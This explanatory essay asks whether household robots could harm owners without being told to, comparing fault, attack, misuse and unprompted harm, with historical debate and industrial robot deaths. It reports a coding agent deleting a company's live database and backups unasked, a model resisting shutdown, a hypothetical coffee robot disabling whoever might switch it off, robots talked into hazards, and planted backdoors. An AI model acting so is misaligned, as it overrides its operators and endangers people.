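# Could a Robot Turn on Its Owner Without Being Told To? Initiative, Software Faults and Viruses

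## What would count as a robot turning on its owner?

A household robot is a machine that moves around a home and does chores, such as folding laundry or loading a dishwasher. The newest models are roughly human-shaped and respond to spoken requests. People disagree about whether such a machine could harm its owner without being told to. Some think a machine does only what somebody made it do, so any harm must come from an order, a software fault or a virus. Others think a system that works out its own steps towards a goal can arrive at a harmful step that nobody had in mind.

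The dispute has become a practical one because the machines are on sale. 1X (2026), an American robot maker, announced in April that its California factory had begun full-scale production of NEO, a humanoid for the home, and that it planned the first customer deliveries for the same year. Buyers had taken the whole first year's output, more than 10,000 robots, within five days. These robots can still do only a modest amount on their own. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that another maker, Figure, tested its humanoids on household tasks in 30 homes that were new to them, and they finished 56% of the trials. A trial counted as finished only if the robot completed the whole job.

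### One blow in a kitchen

Suppose an owner asks her household robot to clear the worktop while she cooks. As it moves dishes to the sink, she reaches over to take back a pan she still needs. The robot's arm swings out and hits her in the face, though nobody in the room told it to. A phone video of the incident would look the same under each of four explanations.

A *fault* is an unintended defect in software, hardware or data that makes the robot behave wrongly. For example, an elbow sensor might report the wrong angle, causing the controller to throw the arm outward to correct an error that does not exist.

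An *attack* is deliberate interference by an outsider who changes or takes over what the robot does. For example, someone might break into the robot over the internet and make it swing its arm. A virus, a malicious program that copies itself into other files or programs, is one tool for doing this.

*Misuse* is harm that an owner or operator orders, openly or in disguise. The operator is whoever is directing the robot at the time, who may not be the owner. For example, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article in Czech, a NEO owner can book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset steers the robot through a chore it has not yet learned. In the kitchen, the operator might be an estranged husband who still has the robot's app on his phone.

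*Unprompted harm* is harm a system does in pursuit of a goal, through actions that nobody asked for and no outsider caused. In this case, the robot's sensors and motors all work, its software is unchanged since it left the maker, and its goal is to clear the worktop. The owner is between the robot and the pan, and the robot's quickest plan goes through her. Of the four explanations, only this one fits the ordinary meaning of a robot turning on its owner.

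A robot doesn't need anger, other feelings or consciousness to turn on its owner. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar point about AI systems in general, that a completely unconscious one could still be dangerous if it can tell when people are overseeing it and adapt its behaviour to that. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) judged the film version, in which robots become self-aware and rebel, "probably the least likely path" to a dangerous system.

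### From the request to the arm

Following the owner's request through the robot helps show where each cause could enter. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-part design that dominates among current commercial robots.

The robot first takes in sound and images through its microphones and cameras. A speech-recognition model turns the owner's voice into text, and a vision model turns the images into a description the rest of the system can use.

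The text then goes to a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, which interprets the request and plans what to do. The model also receives a standing prompt from the robot's maker. In a simplified example from Huang and colleagues, this prompt assigns the model a role, lists the actions it may choose, and requires it to choose none when a request is ambiguous, unsupported or unsafe. On many commercial robots, the model runs on a remote server.

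Its output is a short abstract plan, such as "walk forward one metre". A translation layer defined by the maker matches each step to a stored skill. Small, fast models and control algorithms then turn the skill into limb paths and motor commands. The arm moves, the cameras pick up the changed kitchen, and the cycle begins again.

Programmers once wrote nearly all of a robot's behaviour, and safety rules relied on that. Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue* that engineers can put a cage around an arm if they know its path in advance. Most robots still work this way or have a person steering them remotely, according to Parada (2026) in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. In the four-part design, by contrast, the speech, vision and language models all get their abilities from data. People write the standing prompt in ordinary sentences, and typically also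 write the table of skills.

Learning is now spreading into the remaining layers. A vision-language-action model is trained to turn camera images and a request directly into robot movements, without a hand-written table in between. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) gives the general form as a function π(A | I, ℓ, q), where A is a short run of future movements, I is the camera images, ℓ is the instruction, and q is the robot's readings of its own joints. The owner's words are thus one of three inputs, and the model's response to them depends on its parameters, typically 3 to 7 billion numbers adjusted during training. One such model, π0, was trained on about 10,000 hours of robots moving under remote human control.

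Some makers use learned networks even for balance. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid controlled by three networks. The slowest interprets the scene and puts the steps of a task in order, a faster one sets targets for every joint 200 times a second, and the third, running 1,000 times a second, keeps the robot upright and coordinates its limbs. This third network learned from more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and from practice in simulation, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher across a full-sized kitchen in four minutes without human help. If it had struck someone, no line of code would have specified that movement.

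A robot's actual movement can also differ from the movement its planning model outputs. *HWAM* (2026), a paper on humanoid control, starts from this difference, which arises because a lower-level controller adjusts the plan for balance and momentum. An arm can therefore end up somewhere the plan didn't put it.

Robots with learned parts still have hand-written limits. SMARTmania reports that the maker of the robot NEO has blocked it from cooking at all at first, and that owners can mark rooms it must not enter. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), developers who use Google's planning model for robots declare which control interfaces it may call. In tests, the model also stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume only once the area was clear, so some safeguards now come from training too.

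### Four meanings of "told"

With the parts laid out, the phrase "nobody told it to" turns out to have four readings.

The simplest kind of instruction is a direct order, such as when the owner says "clear the worktop" and the robot starts. A standing task is an instruction that someone gave earlier and that still applies. NEO's owners give it a schedule by voice or in an app, so a robot that starts tidying an empty kitchen at its scheduled time of nine in the morning is still following an instruction. Orders can conflict with standing tasks. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced a language model's resistance to shutdown to a misguided attempt to finish its task, and the resistance stopped once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority.

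Programmers also tell a robot what to do through its code, but in a different sense from giving it an order. A speed limit or a table of skills applies to every request, even if nobody in the house knows it exists. The maker's standing prompt is hard to class as either code or an order, because it is worded like an instruction but comes from someone the owner has never met.

The loosest sense is a tendency learned in training. If the people in the demonstrations pushed obstacles aside, or if training rewarded speed, the robot may push things out of its way, though nobody chose or requested this behavior.

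The claim that the robot "was never told to hit her" can be true in one sense and false in another. If a programmer typed a plus instead of a minus in the arm controller, no order or standing task called for the blow, but the code commanded it. If the owner's estranged husband sent the command from his phone, the robot was told to hit her, though not by her. If the robot pushed through her to reach the pan, no order, task or line of code called for a blow, but she had ordered it to clear the worktop, and something in training had left it with a tendency to treat an arm as an obstacle. In that last case, one person can correctly say that the robot was only doing what it was told, and another that nobody told it to hit her.

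### Where the causes run together

A real event can have more than one cause. The clearest example so far comes from software and involves an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes a report about a coding agent at PocketOS, a company that serves car-rental businesses. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it met an obstacle. In nine seconds it deleted the company's live database and the backups, "entirely on its own initiative" in the founder's words. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* identifies the obstacle as a credential mismatch and adds that the agent did not ask the founder what to do. The mismatch was a fault, but the agent deleted the data as a step towards a goal, without being asked to.

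A kitchen robot could injure its owner if its faulty camera misidentified her hand as a dish and its planning model, relying on that error, made the robot try again and push harder. She would not be hurt if the camera worked correctly or the robot did not persist.

It is harder to tell a fault from unprompted harm when nothing has broken. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) draws the line by what the system knows. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, while in a mistake it does not know that the harm will follow. If a robot hits its owner because its vision model missed her, that is a mistake, which here counts as a fault. If the vision model registered her and the robot planned a path through her anyway, that is unprompted harm. A robot that registered her but had learned to give too little weight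 to contact with people falls between these cases. The paper uses "know" so broadly that even an instinctive learned bias qualifies, so this robot would also count as misaligned. Some readers will find that a stretch, and an investigator may have trouble establishing what a network registered at all.

It can also be unclear where a defect lies. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) warn that a mismatch between a robot's planning layer and the control layer below it, for instance in timing, can cause unsafe behaviour that neither layer would cause alone. Huang and colleagues observed commercial robots moving when nobody had asked them to, and they partly attribute this to the same kind of mismatch.

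Deliberate interference can look like either a fault or a learned tendency. Yampolskiy notes that a hacker who reverses one sign in the quantity a system maximises could make a program designed to cure cancer produce more of it. He also notes that a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory with no hacker involved. Sinha and colleagues describe backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a chosen signal is present. A robot can inherit a backdoor from its language model if someone planted it in the training data, long before the owner bought the robot.

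Whether an incident counts as an attack or misuse depends on who counts as an operator. In Barez's article, people made robots "go rogue" by talking them into hazardous acts, without hacking the hardware. Under the definitions used here, that is misuse, because anyone who gives the robot instructions is its operator, authorized or not.

Reducing the risk from one cause can increase the risk from another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI systems pursue what people want plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They have far more capable systems in mind, but the same reasoning applies to a household robot, since one that reliably does what its operator intends is also a better tool for an estranged husband who wants to misuse it. They do not think the trade-off is unavoidable in principle.

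### Other ways of sorting the causes

Sinha and colleagues divide the risks of home robots into three groups. *Contextual hazards* are situations where safety depends on the circumstances as well as on the robot's physical state. Some are physical, such as collisions and excessive force. Others take common sense to avoid, such as handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old or leaving a blanket on a space heater. *Misalignment* is behaviour that violates people's values even though the user meant no harm, such as crushing a bag of crisps while picking it up or deceiving the people in charge. *Adversarial actors* are people who misuse a robot's abilities or exploit its weaknesses.

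This scheme sorts cases mainly by the kind of problem a designer must solve, while the four causes sort them by the source of the blow. The scheme therefore has no separate heading for a broken elbow sensor. The sensor's effects fall under contextual hazards, along with blows from a working robot that lacked the judgment to keep clear of a cook. Misalignment is broader than unprompted harm because it also includes rude gestures and movements that only feel unsafe.

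An earlier scheme, by Yampolskiy, sorted dangerous systems by whether they became dangerous on purpose, by mistake, through their environment or independently, and by whether this happened before or after release. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used this scheme as the starting point for its own. Shah and colleagues add a group for structural risks, in which no single person or system is at fault, and warn that their groups overlap and leave gaps.

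| Cause of the blow | Sinha and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Mostly contextual hazards | Mistakes | By mistake, or environment |
| Attack | Adversarial actors | Misuse is the nearest fit | On purpose |
| Misuse | Adversarial actors | Misuse | On purpose |
| Unprompted harm | Misalignment | Misalignment | By mistake, or independently |

The answer in the last row depends on how "independently" is defined. Yampolskiy uses the word only for systems that modify themselves, so he treats a robot that pushes through its owner because its makers trained it towards a badly chosen goal as a design mistake. By that definition, the kitchen robot did not act independently, even though nobody ordered the blow.

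Sinha and colleagues treat misuse and security attacks separately, but under the single heading of adversarial actors. The difference matters to the owner because fixing a security hole in the robot's software may keep out a stranger on the internet but won't stop a husband who misuses his legitimate access. Their account of misuse also includes people who mean no harm, such as a user who tests whether the robot will go along with a mildly unsafe request, or one who accidentally triggers dangerous behaviour with a phrasing the designers didn't anticipate. In the second case, the owner's own words may have caused the robot to hit her, even though she never told it to.

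## Does a machine do only what it is told?

The view that a robot can turn on its owner only through an order, a fault or a virus relies on a broader claim that machines do only what people direct them to do. The English mathematician Ada Lovelace gave this claim its classic form in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine, which would have taken its operations from punched cards, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

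She wanted to guard readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine, but she did not think its results would always be known in advance. She explained that people would not need to have solved a problem beforehand, as long as they knew the series of operations that would solve it. They could even invent arbitrary mathematical laws, set the engine to work on them, and get numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she doubted this would be of much practical use. On her account, someone has to order every operation, but can do so without knowing the result.

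### Turing on surprise

A century later Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, treated her remark as an objection to the idea that machines could think. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) agreed with the scientist Douglas Hartree that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to believe that the engine could learn or think for itself. But the engine was in principle a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could imitate any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have done so too.

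Turing then considered what he thought was a better version of the objection, that a machine can never take people by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mainly because he calculated in a hurry. For instance, he might assume that the voltage was the same at two points in a circuit, forget the assumption, and be astonished by the result. He expected critics to answer that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind, so the machine deserved no credit. He replied that being surprised by a man or a book takes just as much of a creative act. He attributed the whole objection to the false assumption that a person who knows a fact also knows all its consequences at once.

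Turing also wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict its reply to a number they had not yet tried. The result is limited to outsiders who see only the answers, since someone who had the program could have worked out the next reply by hand, given time. A robot's owner is in the same position as those outsiders, because she sees what the robot does but not the billions of numbers that produce its behavior.

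Surprise is weak evidence that a machine has originated anything, because an owner who forgot that she scheduled the vacuuming for nine o'clock will also be surprised when it starts. But Turing did establish that a machine can follow its program exactly and still do something its programmer did not expect.

A machine can go wrong without breaking down. Turing distinguished *errors of functioning* from *errors of conclusion*. In an error of functioning, a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave in ways its designers did not intend. An error of conclusion is a false output from a machine that is working properly. Turing wrote that a machine that draws general conclusions from experience must be expected to make errors of conclusion occasionally, because that method is fallible. In a kitchen robot, a broken elbow sensor causes an error of functioning, while a vision model that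 labels a hand as a dish makes an error of conclusion.

### Wiener's warning

The fullest early argument over the claim took place in the journal *Science* in 1960. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) set out to refute the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many drew from that belief the comforting conclusion that people could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them dangerous as well as effective.

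Wiener granted that people might come to understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but perhaps only long after the machine had finished its task, when criticism would be useless. He compared this to a driver whose car has already hit the wall by the time he reacts. The fastest network in Figure's humanoid robot runs 1,000 times a second, so it has run some 200 times before a bystander can react to a single movement. Wiener also argued that an off switch is not enough, because whoever holds it must know when to use it. He pointed out that a patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because he cannot sense the position of his own body.

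He then turned to learning, using the game of checkers. A simple checkers program scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. The score can be a weighted sum,

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each f measures a factor, such as pieces gained or freedom to move, and each w is the weight the program gives to it. If a programmer fixes the weights, the program's play looks rigid. A learning program stops from time to time, goes back over past games, and works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning. It then plays on with those.

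Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, built a program that learned to play checkers. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction, and a list of factors that he knew to be incomplete and partly redundant. He did not know how much each factor should count, or even whether it should count for or against a move, so he left both unspecified. After 8 or 10 hours of playing, the program could beat him. Norbert Wiener concluded that such programs had escaped their makers' "completely effective control". He added that they could weigh only the factors on the list, and that they were clumsy in the endgame because most of them used the same strategy throughout the game.

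Wiener also worried about the purposes people give to machines. If a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, he wrote, its owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned to fight from war games might win on points while destroying the country it was meant to defend, if the rules for victory left out national survival. He also retold *The Monkey's Paw*, a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener had held this view for at least a decade. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes an article he drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949, which the paper turned down. In it he predicted that machines would do what people asked, "not what we ought to ask them to do".

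### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. Wiener had used Samuel's own program as evidence, and Samuel thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson from it. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes the main steps of his argument.

He began by denying that a machine has a will of any kind. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, and it does not work by magic. This is a strong answer to Wiener's comparison of machines to slaves. Wiener had argued that nobody can be both completely intelligent and completely subservient, and that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his Roman master. But slaves have interests of their own, and nothing suggests that a checkers program does. The reply is much weaker against Wiener's example of the bottle factory, which needs no will to overproduce. Wiener had used magical tales mostly because the magic in them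 carries out wishes literally. Only one of his genies, which had vowed to kill the fisherman who freed it, had a purpose of its own.

Samuel next relied on the principle Wiener had attacked. He wrote that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, apart from infrequent cases of malfunction. That exception is important for a robot's owner, because a malfunctioning arm can break her jaw.

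Samuel then explained where a machine's apparent intentions come from. Some are the programmer's own, specified in advance. The others are "subsidiary intentions", which the machine derives from the programmer's intentions by following rules the programmer also specified. For example, if Samuel gives his program the goal of winning and its rules lead it to sacrifice a piece, the sacrifice is a subsidiary intention.

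Samuel's argument depends heavily on subsidiary intentions. The surplus bottles in Wiener's factory are one example, since they follow from the goal of maximum productivity. By Samuel's definition they trace back to the person who set the goal, although he never wanted them and would have stopped them had he known. The principle that nothing comes out which has not gone in then holds, but only because "put in" now covers every consequence of what people put in, including those nobody has worked out, which is a fallacy Turing had described ten years earlier.

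Samuel added that a machine cannot do any of the things Wiener feared until someone has instructed it how to proceed. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long article in *Fortune*, reported that he expected programs that would modify their own rules, then programs that would modify the way they modified rules, and even machines that would design more powerful ones. But he thought people would stay in charge, because they would have to show the machines how at each stage and would come to understand more themselves in learning to do so.

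Samuel also told Burck that the program beat him because it had a perfect memory, great accuracy and enough speed to complete in seconds an analysis that would take a man years, not because it used knowledge closed to humans. Samuel meant this to make the machine seem less impressive, but it supports what Wiener had written about speed, because a programmer who would need years to check a move cannot approve it before the machine plays it.

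Samuel's last step was to argue that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of artificial intelligence, accepted something close to the second option. They argued in Burck's article that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer, since genes program him at birth and the rest depends on how he absorbs what life gives him. If they were right, having outside origins does not distinguish a machine's behaviour from a burglar's. If Samuel was right that human will is special, then machines have no will, but it still doesn't follow that the factory owner intended the bottles.

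### The exception that grew

Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception to his argument, which was that people might one day build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. By 1964 researchers had begun building machines loosely modelled on nerve cells. Burck described the Perceptron, built by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, which improved at recognising letters and numbers as successful responses strengthened its connections. Samuel put the chance of building a reasonable facsimile of the brain at about the same as that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. He said the odds would improve only as people came to understand thinking better, and that their control would improve along with their understanding.

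Nobody has built a copy of the brain, but the learned parts of today's robots descend from the line of work Samuel set aside, and his reason for confidence has not held up well. Engineers now train networks, such as Figure's balance network, to do things they could not write out rules for. They can build such a network without being able to say what each of its numbers does. Their ability to build these networks has grown faster than their understanding of them, which Samuel did not expect.

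Someone defending Samuel could correctly point out that the engineers instructed the network how to proceed, because they wrote the training procedure. But that procedure is a very general instruction to adjust the numbers until the results improve. It does not specify what the robot will do when a cook reaches across the worktop.

### Where Wiener and Samuel agreed

In *God and Golem, Inc*, a book he completed in 1963, Wiener restated his case without relying on a likeness between machines and slaves. He wrote that the danger of magic in the old tales is that it "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected the same of automatic machines, especially those that learn. A goal-seeking machine would not necessarily seek its owners' goals unless somebody had designed it to, and the designer would have to foresee every step of the process.

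People usually get what they want by checking their progress and turning back when something looks wrong. Wiener thought the risk of catastrophe rose sharply when that checking took place inside a machine that nobody could inspect until it had finished. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle that let him take over. He also thought fail-safe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, were useful against dangers that designers already understood but of very little value against those they had not recognised.

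Samuel continued to disagree with Wiener. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on one of Wiener's early papers, Samuel (1981) accused him of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and of blaming the computer for human failings. But Samuel endorsed Wiener's statement in that paper that the danger of machines lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not in an independent will.

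That sentence is compatible with almost all of Wiener's later examples. The factory owner asked for the wrong thing, and the war planners left survival out of the rules. The two men disagreed mainly about whether people would notice such mistakes in time.

### What Asimov's laws take for granted

The best-known answer to the fear of rebellious robots is the Three Laws of Robotics, which the American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov first set out in full in his 1942 story *Runaround*. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two laws.

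Asimov called the widespread fear that artificial beings will rise up against their makers the *Frankenstein complex*, after Mary Shelley's novel. He thought the fear was misplaced because robots were tools, and engineers would routinely give them safeguards, just as they put handles on knives.

The laws work only if the robot can recognise human beings and what would injure them, and can predict the results of its actions and of doing nothing. The ranking must also settle every conflict between the laws, and nobody can be allowed to tamper with them. In the kitchen, the First Law protects the cook only if the vision system has detected her arm and the planner has predicted the contact.

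Many of Asimov's plots depend on one of these conditions failing. In *Runaround*, two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Because the robot is expensive, its makers have strengthened the Third Law, which requires it to protect itself. The weakly worded order and the strengthened law balance, so the robot circles the pool endlessly, which nobody told it to do, while the men run out of time. In *Little Lost Robot* (1947), a manufacturer has shortened the First Law for a few robots so that they will not interfere with risky work. An exasperated man tells one of them to go and lose itself. It obeys by hiding among identical robots, and when a human investigator identifies it, it moves to attack her.

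The Frankenstein complex also covers only one of two different fears. Burck opened his article with both Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until the boy nearly drowns. The monster has a grievance against its maker, while the broom does harm by carrying out its order promptly and well. Dismissing the monster as a fantasy, as Asimov did, does not address the fear of the broom.

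### The dispute today

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador shared much of Samuel's position in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a *Scientific American* essay of September 2019. They argued that people wrongly assume intelligence comes with a drive to dominate, because evolution happened to give humans both. Natural selection gave animals an instinct for survival, but AI systems have no such history. In their view, AI systems will therefore not want power or self-preservation unless somebody builds in those desires.

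Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, answered within days in a public online discussion. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If a person might switch the robot off and it can disable that person first, doing so is its best plan for fetching the coffee, even though nobody gave it hatred, ambition or a survival instinct. A harmless goal can thus lead to unwanted actions, an argument Steve Omohundro had developed at length in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008).

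LeCun accepted that such a robot was possible but thought it would take extraordinary incompetence to build one. He replied that the robot would have no reason to stay switched on once it had delivered the coffee. He also argued that sensible designers would write safeguards into its goal and keep a way to add more when something unforeseen went wrong.

The two sides disagreed about whether designers can be relied on to think of enough safeguards, or to correct the goal before a bad plan causes harm. Neither believed that a coffee robot would develop a lust for power. Wiener and Samuel had left their argument at roughly the same point. LeCun's remedy of adding safeguards later works well for mistakes that people survive and notice, but it is less reassuring for an owner whose injury alerts the designers to the fault.

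Evidence since then suggests that competent people do leave gaps. A task and an obstacle were enough to lead the coding agent to delete PocketOS's live database, without any drive of its own. LeCun's supporters can fairly reply that the company could have prevented the loss with ordinary engineering, by keeping the agent's credentials away from its live data.

### Tracing an act back to people

The same argument underlies all these exchanges, and it seems hard to resist. The argument is that whatever a machine does follows from its design, its training, and the instructions and circumstances it meets. People design the machine, choose its training and give it instructions, so everything it does traces back to people, and it never does anything it was not told to do.

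The premises are roughly true. The one about circumstances is the weakest, since nobody supplied the cat that runs under a robot's feet, but people did decide how the robot would respond to cats, or neglected to decide. The mistake is in the final step, which treats "traces back to people" as if it meant "told". Every move that Samuel's checkers program played traced back to Samuel, who wrote the code and chose the list of factors. Yet he did not choose the moves that beat him, and he could not have foreseen them without years of work.

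Samuel's principle holds only if "told" covers everything from a direct order to a tendency learned in training. An owner who says that nobody told the robot to hit her is using the word more narrowly, and the fact that people made the robot does not contradict her. A complete account of what caused the blow could go back through the training data to the engineers who gathered it without including anyone who had the blow in mind.

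In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener warned against people who are drawn to machines partly because they want to escape responsibility for a dangerous decision by handing it to a device that seems objective and that they do not fully understand. A robot's maker may truthfully report that nobody told the robot to strike its owner, but the maker still chose the robot's goal and decided that it was ready to sell.

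## What has caused the harm that robots have done so far?

Robots have killed people since at least 1979. Most of the known victims were factory workers rather than owners, and most of the robots were repeating fixed programs. Investigators examined some of these deaths closely, but the only detailed account of others comes from a lawsuit. The evidence on the 2026 incidents involving humanoid robots comes mostly from short videos.

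### Williams and Urada

The first person known to have been killed by a robot was Robert Williams, 25, who worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The plant stored castings in an automated system five storeys high, where one-ton wheeled vehicles with mechanical arms moved them on and off the shelves. On 25 January 1979 Williams climbed into the racks, and one of the arms struck and killed him. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports that the robot went on working and nobody found him for 30 minutes.

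Accounts differ on why Williams was up there. Sullivan, a judge of the Michigan Court of Appeals, wrote that he had gone in to investigate a malfunction, and dated the death to 26 January. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* states that he was fetching a part himself because the robot was too slow.

A jury ordered the manufacturer, Litton, to pay Williams's family $10 million. The family had argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. Litton settled for less and then tried to recover the money from Ford. It said Ford had promised to train its workers and keep them out of the storage area unless the lock-out system was on. Justice Levin (1989), in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.*, rejected the claim because Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such losses. His opinion for the Michigan Supreme Court mentions a "malfunctioning robotic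 machine", but the dispute was about who should pay, so the court did not need to establish what had malfunctioned. Williams could have died because the system sent an arm to the wrong place, or because it worked normally but could not detect a man in the racks.

Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died on 4 July 1981 at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan, while checking a robot that had malfunctioned. Opening the safety barrier around it should have cut the power. According to most accounts he went over the barrier instead, so the power stayed on, and he seems to have started the robot by accident. It pinned him against a neighbouring machine. The Hustle, a business newsletter, reports that he opened the barrier, in which case a faulty power cut-off contributed to his death.

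His colleagues could not stop the robot because they did not know how to operate it. The local labour standards bureau investigated and blamed the workers' unfamiliarity with the machines and the lack of regulation. Newspapers abroad, meanwhile, reported that a robot had stabbed a man to death.

### A robot that did what its program required

Investigators learned far more about a death in July 1984 at an American supplier to the car industry. About a month later, a team from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research institute for workplace safety, photographed the site and interviewed managers and co-workers. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) reports the findings.

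The robot, a Unimate according to CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, ran a 27-step program that took about a minute. It pulled a casting out of one machine, dipped it in a tank to cool, and fed it into a press for trimming. A safety rail with a gate kept people back but left gaps of 32 and 19 inches at its ends. The company had installed a steel post near the robot to stop the arm if it swung out of control.

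The victim was a 34-year-old operator with 15 years' experience. He climbed the rail or walked through a gap, perhaps to blow scrap metal off the floor with an air hose. The robot rotated as programmed, and its rear end pinned him against the post. It stalled but kept pressing on his chest because it had not completed the movement. The operator of the next machine became curious after hearing the air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Co-workers failed to free the man with the robot's hand-held controller, and the director of manufacturing finally released him with a controller from another robot. He died five days later.

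Sanderson and colleagues concluded that the major factor may have been the man's own behaviour. Less than three weeks earlier he had finished a training course that warned operators never to enter the area while the robot was running, and his co-workers had warned him too. But they also found that the rail was easy to get past, and that neither he nor the management had noticed that the post created a place where the robot could trap somebody. They advised against such posts and suggested software that reverses a robot when it meets an obstruction, which one American manufacturer had already developed.

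This death does not clearly fit any of the four causes. Nobody attacked the robot or ordered it to do harm, and a machine that repeats 27 fixed steps is not choosing its own way to reach a goal. The death counts as the result of a fault only if the robot's inability to detect people counts as a defect. The blow in the kitchen therefore has another possible explanation. The robot may have carried out a movement that somebody had reasonably programmed, unable to detect that its owner was in the way.

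Sanderson and colleagues compared the case with four earlier deaths in Japan. All five victims were experienced workers who had entered the robot's working area to fix a problem, against safety measures. In each case the robot struck the worker from behind and pushed him against other equipment. One died because a colleague started a welding robot while the victim was still within its reach, so that robot moved on an instruction, though not one to hurt anyone.

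Malfunctions were more prominent in a later Japanese count. In 1987, Associated Press' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots* quoted a Labour Ministry official who counted ten deaths in nine years. Six occurred when robots made unexpected movements, such as turning left instead of right. An unexpected movement is not always a malfunction, because a robot following its program can surprise a worker who doesn't know the next step. In 1985, the International Labour Organization attributed most robot mishaps to human error, according to Reuters' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. Both explanations often apply to the same accident, since workers like Urada went near the robot because it had already gone wrong.

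### How many people, and doing what

Layne searched the US government's census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. The search found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year. The annual number stayed roughly level, although the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to about 400,000.

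Two newer studies cover injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) analysed severe-injury reports held by the US workplace safety regulator. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) used insurance claims, which also include minor injuries.

| Study | Cases | Share with fixed robots | Common harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 41 deaths, US, 1992–2017 | 83% | Crushing in running machinery |
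| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | 77 accidents with severe injuries, US, 2015–2022 | 70% | Finger amputations, fractures |
| Suresh and colleagues | 1,076 claims, Ohio, 2001–2020 | 87% | Open wounds, bruises |

At least 24 of the 41 deaths that Layne studied happened during maintenance. Of the 17 for which the type of maintenance was recorded, 12 happened while the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) also found that accidents in Japan most often happened after people entered a robot's working area for maintenance or inspection.

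The usual protection is lockout, which means cutting a machine's power and locking the switch so that nobody can restart it. Layne describes several deaths that NIOSH and its state partners investigated individually, and in each one the robot still had power. One worker was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it started up again. Another was looking for tools on top of a robot when the moulding machine that the robot served began its next cycle.

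Mobile robots caused fewer accidents than bolted-down arms, but they are more like a household robot. They were involved in 23 of the 77 severe accidents and mainly broke people's legs and feet.

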